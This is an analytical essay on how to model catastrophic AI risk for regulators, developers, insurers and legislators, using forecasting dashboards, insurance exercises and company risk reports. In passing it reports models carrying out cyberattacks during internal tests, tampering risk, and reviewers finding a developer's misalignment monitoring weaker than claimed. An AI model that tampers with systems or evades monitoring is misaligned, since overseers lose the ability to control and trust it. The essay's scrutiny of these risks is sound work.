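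*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a similar point about the whole calculation. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, but the theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the disaster would then have a probability of 1 in 100, the possible flaw adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, ten times the calculated figure. The paper uses estimates of the danger from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its test case. An integrated model needs this correction at least as much as a narrow one, since it has more parts that could be wrong.

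### Harm counted twice

If scenarios overlap, their sum may be too high, so it is no longer a lower bound. Suppose one team estimates that attacks on hospitals cost $60 million a year, and another estimates that attacks using stolen passwords cost $50 million. If $20 million of each estimate comes from attacks on hospitals using stolen passwords, the combined cost is $90 million, not $110 million.

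Some published forecasts of AI risk can't be added up because the risks overlap. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The category for AI with dangerous capabilities covered weapons development and cyber offence, but there was also a separate category for cyberattacks and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent if the 18 risks were independent, but no higher than the probability of the most likely one if they overlapped completely.

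Forecasters have noticed the problem. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published separate probabilities for possible precursors of existential catastrophe. In a comment on the list, a forecaster warns of an overlap with the AI forecast and doubts whether wars caused by AI belong there.

Within a chain of steps, double counting instead makes the risk look too small. Suppose security software stops 40 percent of attacks. If experts allow for the software when estimating both the chance that attackers install malware and the chance that they run it, the model multiplies by 0.6 twice instead of once, and the result is 40 percent too low. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by leaving out any step whose causes of failure an earlier step already covers.

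An integrated event tree prevents overlap between scenarios because each possible future follows only one path. Separate teams can get the same benefit from a shared grid, as long as each attack fits in only one cell. For example, a grid might classify every attack by attacker, target and method. Such a grid makes the teams' risk estimates easier to add up, but it may have no place for an attack that nobody expected.

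### Searching for missing scenarios

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a systematic search for hazards. They work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and they think current assessments concentrate too much on commonly discussed dangers. In a power station, engineers can examine each component and ask how it might fail. AI systems are hard to divide in this way, so the method starts from four kinds of features:

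- what the system can do
- what it knows about fields such as biology and cybersecurity
- its affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that allow it to act
- the parts of society or nature that it could harm.

Assessors take one feature at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider both dangerous things the system might do well and useful things it might do badly. For each hazard, they trace the steps forward from the feature to the harm and backward from the harm to its causes. Finally, they place the scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands.

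A more thorough version also uses a grid to examine the features in pairs, since two features may be dangerous only in combination. Sometimes the danger requires three. For example, strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that would be impossible if any one were missing. Checking every group of three would take too long, so assessors rely on known threats and their own ideas. They also have a list of ways harm can spread. For example, if many hospitals adopt similar AI systems, the same bias could affect diagnoses at all of them.

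Wisakanto and colleagues give up depth for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues complain that the result is a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". This complaint would be fair if each scenario needed a month of expert work, but the method's broad bands require much less. Assessors can also choose a quicker version that covers only broad groups of features. It is harder to judge whether the search finds important hazards that other methods miss, because the 2025 paper describes the tool as a spreadsheet in its first user tests.

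The method is better at finding scenarios than at estimating their combined risk. Its categories overlap on purpose, so that a hazard missed in one may be found in another. The tool summarises the results by taking the highest risk level in each group instead of adding up the scenarios. This avoids double counting, but a system with fifty dangerous scenarios can get the same score as a system with one. Wisakanto and colleagues also want better methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems, which assessments of one system at a time tend to miss.

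Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, covers a much smaller set of risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental risk
- geopolitical risk.

Chin maps an example scenario for each risk as a flowchart from hazard to harm, without probabilities. In the weapons case, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Six pathways are much easier to manage than hundreds. But Chin selected them from risks that researchers already discuss, so they are less likely to reveal an unfamiliar danger.

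Chin also classifies risks along seven dimensions, which may be more useful for finding gaps. These include whether the harm is intentional, whether one agent or several cause it, and whether events follow a simple chain or reinforce one another. Another dimension separates direct effects from later ones, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment caused by AI. Analysts could classify their existing scenarios along these dimensions to see what is missing. The nine cyber models, for example, would all be classified as intentional harm, leaving accidents uncovered. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

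### A check from above

Analysts can also check coverage by asking forecasters for the total risk directly and comparing it with the sum of the scenario risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), that could provide such a total. Its forecasters are AI models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts run weekly, and each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

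The dashboard defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. The table gives the median forecasts from September 10, 2026, with the difference between them in the last column.

| Period | Catastrophe from any cause | Catastrophe caused by AI | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| By 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% | 0.63 |
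| By 2050 | 8.5% | 6% | 2.5 |
| By 2100 | 19% | 12.3% | 6.7 |

The institute's panel of human experts answered similar questions in May and June 2026 and gave lower figures. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, and the chance of one caused by AI at 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

The figures pass the simplest test, because the risk from AI is always smaller than the total. A fuller test would need separate forecasts for nuclear war, natural pandemics and every other cause, all using the same definition of catastrophe. The dashboard covers epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI, but its thresholds are for smaller harms, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. These categories can also overlap, so adding their risks would not give the total. For example, an epidemic that someone starts with the help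 of AI might belong to more than one category.

The last column also has an odd pattern. It implies that the risk from causes other than AI is 0.03 percent in the first year, about 0.18 percent a year from then until the end of 2030, and about 0.09 percent a year from 2031 to 2050. There could be a real reason for the temporary rise. For example, AI might make wars more likely without being their immediate cause, and the dashboard's definition attributes a catastrophe to AI only if AI is the immediate cause.

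But the pattern could also come from taking medians, which may not add up even when each forecaster's numbers do. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 1, 2 and 6 percent, and the risk from everything else at 6, 2 and 1 percent. If the risks do not overlap, their totals are 7, 4 and 7 percent. The medians are then 2 percent for AI, 2 percent for everything else and 7 percent for the total. To check whether the parts add up, analysts should compare them with the total within each model's forecasts before taking medians.

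The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 also vary too much for a precise check, ranging from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). That 6-point gap is more than twice the 2.5 points left for all other causes.

A rough check can still be useful. If all the available scenario models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.05 percent, the dashboard's 0.47 percent would suggest either that the models omit important scenarios or that the dashboard's forecasts are too high. An official could not tell which, but would have a reason to investigate. The institute reports that an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. This is good evidence of general forecasting skill but weaker evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes decades away, because nobody can score those forecasts yet. The check is also less independent than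 it seems, because AI models that search the web may read the estimates that analysts want to test.

### How much an integrated model captures

An integrated model can easily include a shared cause, but someone has to estimate how strong its effect is. The table repeats the example of the war and the two catastrophes for different strengths of that effect, with the probability of war fixed at 0.2.

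| Probability of each catastrophe if there is a war | Probability if there is no war | Overall probability of each | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.09 | 0.0090 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0145 |
| 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0337 |

Each catastrophe has the same overall probability in every row, so knowing those probabilities exactly would not show which row is right. The choice matters because the chance of both catastrophes is four times as high in the last row as in the first. If the second row is true but the analysts use the third, their answer of 0.0145 will be further from the truth than if they had ignored the war. Including a connection improves the estimate only if analysts have a reasonable idea of its size. Otherwise, they should try the whole range and see whether the decision changes.

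Few estimates of such sizes exist. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports one from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5 percent, when the experts assumed AI had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

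AIRO provides another estimate. Each AI model forecast how capable the best AI system would be six months later, then reconsidered its risk forecasts assuming faster progress than it had forecast. This raised the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Both this figure and the biosecurity estimate are judgments rather than measurements, and a forecast that assumes faster progress may also reflect other differences, such as weaker regulation. But an integrated model requires numbers like these, and forecasters produced both by answering a specific question.

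The large models built so far have not done better. MTAIR's working model put numbers on only one detailed argument, and the 2006 bioterrorism model kept attackers' choices fixed when defences changed. A single diagram may still help people notice a missing connection or trade-off, but they would not know from this how strong it is.

Separate teams can include a shared cause without merging their models. If two teams each modeled a different catastrophe and published its probability with and without a war, an official could use those probabilities and the probability of the war to calculate the chance of both catastrophes. The teams would have to agree on what counts as a war, and two probabilities each might not be enough if the catastrophes shared other causes. They would also have to keep the list of shared causes short, because each extra yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities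 a team must publish.

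## Whether one model can serve different audiences

An integrated model that included every shared cause would still have to serve people who make different decisions. A regulator decides whether to allow an AI system, its developer decides which safeguards to improve, and an insurer decides what to charge for covering it. They may all ask how dangerous the system is, but an answer suitably cautious for one can mislead another.

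### Regulators and auditors

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess systemic risks, roughly those large enough to harm society as a whole. A code of practice sets out one way to do so. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe it in *AI Act Documents* as a voluntary tool for complying with the law. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for systemic risk modelling with "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and that experts disagree about what they are.

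Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often have to use methods as good as the best available. A less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A crude model could do this if even its most pessimistic estimate were far below any level of concern. A regulator applying this rule needs a credible upper bound more than a precise central estimate, because a central estimate could not rule out systemic risk, however detailed the model behind it.

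California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues summarize this as a risk that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To apply the definition, analysts need the probability of an event that large, which a model of total yearly damage may not provide. For example, the ransomware model's total of about $102 million a year comes from attacks that each typically cause less than a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. A 1 percent annual chance of a single $10 billion attack would have almost the same expected damage and would clearly meet the definition.

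SB 53's threshold is also very different from those in research on global catastrophes. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, a global catastrophe has to kill about 800 million people. Even an accurate forecast of such an event would be almost no help to a company trying to comply with the law.

Auditors check other people's estimates, so they mostly need the assumptions and evidence behind those estimates, in a form that lets them substitute their own figures. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

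### Developers and their reviewers

An AI developer has to decide whether to release a system, whether to let its own staff use it, and which safeguards to improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers three threats: misalignment (AI acting on aims its developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic built a separate threat model for each and formalised only the one for misalignment. Anthropic thus chose purpose-specific models to assess its own systems, although it published them together.

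The misalignment model is a chain of claims whose probabilities are expressed in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and supports this with four narrower claims, each using "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Other claims separate reversible from irreversible threats, and internal from external use. This structure helps staff see which safeguards matter most, but it is much less useful to anyone who has to set a numerical limit or a price.

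The same is true of the overall rating. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. An insurer could not tell from these ratings whether the company thought the risk had doubled or grown tenfold.

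METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October, working from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

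A reader who wanted only the overall rating would have reached much the same answer from either version. But a regulator deciding how far to rely on Anthropic's monitoring could have been too confident after reading the public version. The review was fairly brief, and Anthropic could veto or redact it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

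### Insurers

Insurers use catastrophe models to decide how much capital to hold against a very bad year, whom to cover and at what price. Tom Philp, founder of Maximum Information, argues in *Global Reinsurance* that no single model is necessarily best for both capital planning and underwriting. The most credible model of a whole portfolio's losses may suit capital planning, while underwriters may care more about differences between locations. One flood model might include local terrain and flood defences in detail, while another uses the same method in every country. Philp considers both valid because they are used to answer different questions.

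Philp has a commercial interest in the subject, having worked with the modelling organisation Oasis LMF on guidance for choosing models. Philp's argument also supports modules as much as separate models, because it treats catastrophe models as sets of connected components that users can assemble to suit a decision.

Insurers lack the kind of records for AI that flood models rely on. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while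 malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud services return within a week.

Insurers estimate their total losses, then calculate how much they and the government would each pay. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent respond. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused over $240 billion in losses. Carpenter and colleagues want the Treasury to run the same kind of exercise for AI disasters.

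A formula in an earlier paper, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, helps to show what such an exercise could provide:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and Z is the loss from each one. A data call gives information about Z for one scenario but none about N. An insurer could therefore use the results to work out whether it would survive a particular disaster, but not whether the risk exceeds a regulator's limit on probability. The earlier paper proposes that underwriters estimate probabilities as well as losses, independently of the scenario writers, who might overestimate how likely their own scenarios are.

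Even the loss from a single event matters differently to the parties who share it. In an invented example, an insurer pays the first $1 billion of claims and 20 percent of the rest, and the government pays the other 80 percent. With $3 billion of claims, the insurer pays $1.4 billion and the government $1.6 billion. If the claims double to $6 billion, the insurer's payment rises by 43 percent to $2 billion, while the government's rises by 150 percent to $4 billion. A model that estimates the largest losses imprecisely might therefore be good enough for the insurer but inadequate for the government.

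Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters might be global or trigger one another, which a scenario set in Virginia does not capture. But they argue that losses from a biological or cyber attack would resemble those insurers already study, whether or not AI caused the attack. This argument is reasonable for attacks with familiar effects, but much less so for loss of control.

Investors would need something different. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, which would pay investors interest but could lose them their money if a disaster occurred. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its safety practices, as measured by an independent index. To set the surcharges fairly, the index would have to compare developers consistently, even if nobody knew the total risk well.

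### Legislators and the public

Legislators decide whether to create new rules, so they need to know what drives a risk, how uncertain the estimates are and whether someone they trust has checked them. Meeting these needs can be hard. In late November 2026, for example, the chair of a British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about a second METR study, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

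White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, summarised METR's findings in a reply on December 4. METR had concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, but considered very uncertain, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A committee considering a limit on how fast AI can improve AI would need the second finding at least as much as the first, but the second is less certain.

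The committee could not examine the evidence for either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. White refused to give the committee the unredacted version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

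Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues favoured tiered disclosure for such cases. The public would see the broad findings, while trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and parameters. Participants thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. Legislators could then ask a government institute with access to the details to check the evidence for them. They would still have to trust the institute, but they would no longer rely solely on the company and its chosen reviewer.

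### One estimate and two proper uses

Suppose a model gives an AI system a median annual probability of catastrophe of 1 percent, with a 95th percentile of 8 percent. The modellers see a 5 percent chance that the true probability is above 8 percent. A regulator wants to be 95 percent sure that any system it approves is below a limit of 5 percent. It should therefore use the 95th percentile rather than the median, and refuse approval until there are better safeguards or better evidence.

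A budget-holder with the same estimate is considering a programme that would halve the risk of a catastrophe costing $10 billion. This decision depends on expected harm, and therefore on the average probability. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could be wrong by a large factor, the average is about 2.2 percent.

| Figure used | Probability of catastrophe | Expected yearly saving from halving it |
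|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | $50 million |
| Average | 2.2% | $110 million |
| Upper bound | 8% | $400 million |

A budget-holder who used the median would wrongly reject the programme if it cost $80 million a year, and one who used the regulator's figure would wrongly fund it at $200 million a year. So the regulator can be right to refuse approval because of an 8 percent risk while the budget-holder is right to reject a $200 million programme that would halve that risk.

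As in the earlier example of two attack routes, supporters of an integrated model can fairly reply that one model could supply all three figures, each in a different report.

### What one model can and cannot supply

It is easy to display one result in different ways, but someone must choose the wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would be more informative than "less than two".

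"Less than two" and "roughly two" are both accurate descriptions of 1.97. But SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's own threshold for concern was a doubling of the pace of progress, so the first sounded like a pass and the second like a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treated the level of risk and the crossing of the threshold as separate questions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. A single risk model could have supported both conclusions, as long as its users did not infer one from the other.

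Differences in variables are harder to handle. The regulator in the example needs the probability of a catastrophe, whereas the insurer needs an estimate of the claims on its own policies. To estimate claims from that probability, modellers would have to add data on who is insured, for what and up to what amount. The regulator has no use for these details, and the insurer may not want to share them.

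Audiences also need estimates for different time spans. An insurer might set prices for one year, while a legislature may want a law to last for decades. Modellers could easily convert one period into another if the annual risk were constant, but forecasters don't appear to expect that for AI. The dashboard's median forecast of an AI catastrophe was 0.01 percent for the next 12 months and 0.47 percent by 2030. At a constant rate, the 12-month risk would grow to only about 0.04 percent by the end of 2030. The longer forecast is eleven times higher, presumably because the forecasters expect AI and its uses to change. A one-year model built around today's systems would not include those changes.

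Users may also want different assumptions. A developer deciding whether it needs a safeguard has to estimate the risk without that safeguard, while an insurer wants the risk with whatever safeguards the customer uses. One model can produce both estimates if it includes the safeguard as a variable that users can switch off. If each estimate in the model already assumes present safeguards, the modellers have to go back to the experts for estimates without them.

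A large enough model could in principle contain every variable, period and assumption its users need, but it would have the problems of cost and weak evidence described earlier, and its builders would have to check it separately for each use. A shared model is therefore most practical for audiences that want the same quantity over the same period and differ only in how cautious they need to be. The threshold and scenario models for cyber risk differ in more than their level of caution.

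### The power to frame the problem

The people who run an official model decide what counts as harm, how far ahead to look and which remedies to include. If the model covers only sudden disasters, a slow loss of human control will not appear in its results. As with Carlsmith's argument, critics might be able to enter their own numbers but not change what is being estimated.

Spreading the work among companies does not remove this power. Anthropic writes its own risk assessments and sets the thresholds it compares them with. Its August report includes changes to two of these thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold as its understanding improves, but outsiders will wonder whether it moved the threshold because it was about to cross it.

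Some workshop participants saw the IPCC as a possible pattern for AI, since it draws on many independently built models and a central body reports the overall view. But Jackson and colleagues write that because the IPCC works by consensus, governments that preferred low estimates could put pressure on it, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. AI companies and the countries that host them would have similar motives to press for low estimates.

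Having many models creates the opposite problem, because each party can pick the one it likes. Suppose the true risk is 2 percent and five honest teams each estimate it, typically missing by a factor of 3 in either direction. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.6 percent and the highest about 7 percent. A company could cite the lowest and a campaign group the highest, without either inventing a number. Adding more models would widen this range, even if the average became more accurate.

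A regulator can limit this by naming the model for each decision before anyone sees the results, and by requiring companies to publish the results of every model they ran. But the first rule gives power back to whoever chooses the model, and the second is hard to enforce because a company can easily hide an estimate made only for its own staff.

### Auditing the choices behind a model

In 2013, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed another remedy, a checklist of seven rules called sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis tests only a model's inputs, whereas an audit also examines why people built the model and how they use it. Auditors look for unstated assumptions, check whether anyone has exaggerated or understated the uncertainty, and ask whether the model addresses the right question.

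In the example of the 1 percent median, an auditor would want to know who chose the 95th percentile as the upper bound, and when. If the upper bound were the 85th percentile, the figure would fall from 8 percent to about 3.7 percent and the system would meet the 5 percent limit, with no change in the system or the evidence. Similarly, adjusting the parameters of the 2006 bioterrorism model would not have revealed that managers needed a comparison of defences instead of a ranking of biological agents.

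Such an audit could help with both political problems by exposing the choices built into an official model and making a convenient choice among several models harder to defend. But auditors can only examine what they are allowed to see. In its study of Anthropic's research, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That disclosure is valuable, but readers still wouldn't know what the redacted evidence would have shown. Auditors also cannot settle whether catastrophe should be defined as 50 deaths or 800 million, because that is a political choice.

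### Who pays for the models and keeps them current

Some workshop participants thought developers should produce at least the basic risk models, since they create the systems, and outside evaluators should then test and extend them. This puts the cost on the companies that cause the risk, but it also lets them draft the models first, and later reviewers may find it hard to depart from that draft. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random to reduce conflicts of interest. They also report support for legally protecting people who disclose a danger before anyone has a remedy, because people who fear being sued have good reason to keep quiet.

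Governments could pay for some of the work. Carpenter and colleagues put the government's cost for the terrorism insurance programme at $4 million to $7 million a year, which is very little compared with the losses it studies. That figure excludes staff time at the hundreds of insurance companies that produce the estimates, more than 700 in 2017 by one count. An AI version would probably also need more scenarios and more technical advice.

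The users need updates at different times. A yearly exercise suits insurers that renew policies every year. For AI risk models, workshop participants preferred to update when the evidence changed, for example after a much more capable system was released or a new kind of attack appeared. Outside review adds delay. METR published its review of the automated research section on November 5, nearly four months after July 15, the date of the models it covered. That may be soon enough for a legislature, but it is too late to help decide whether staff should start using those models.

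Shared data may be easier to fund than a shared model. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to give insurers the data they lack on how often losses occur and how large they are. It would follow the example of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Workshop participants cited the same system as a way around companies' reluctance to report directly to a regulator, but they wanted an AI version to be independent of both industry and government, and NASA is a government agency. CSIS calls the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it. Regulators, developers and insurers could all use its records in their own models, though the records would be of little help in modeling catastrophes that have never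 happened.
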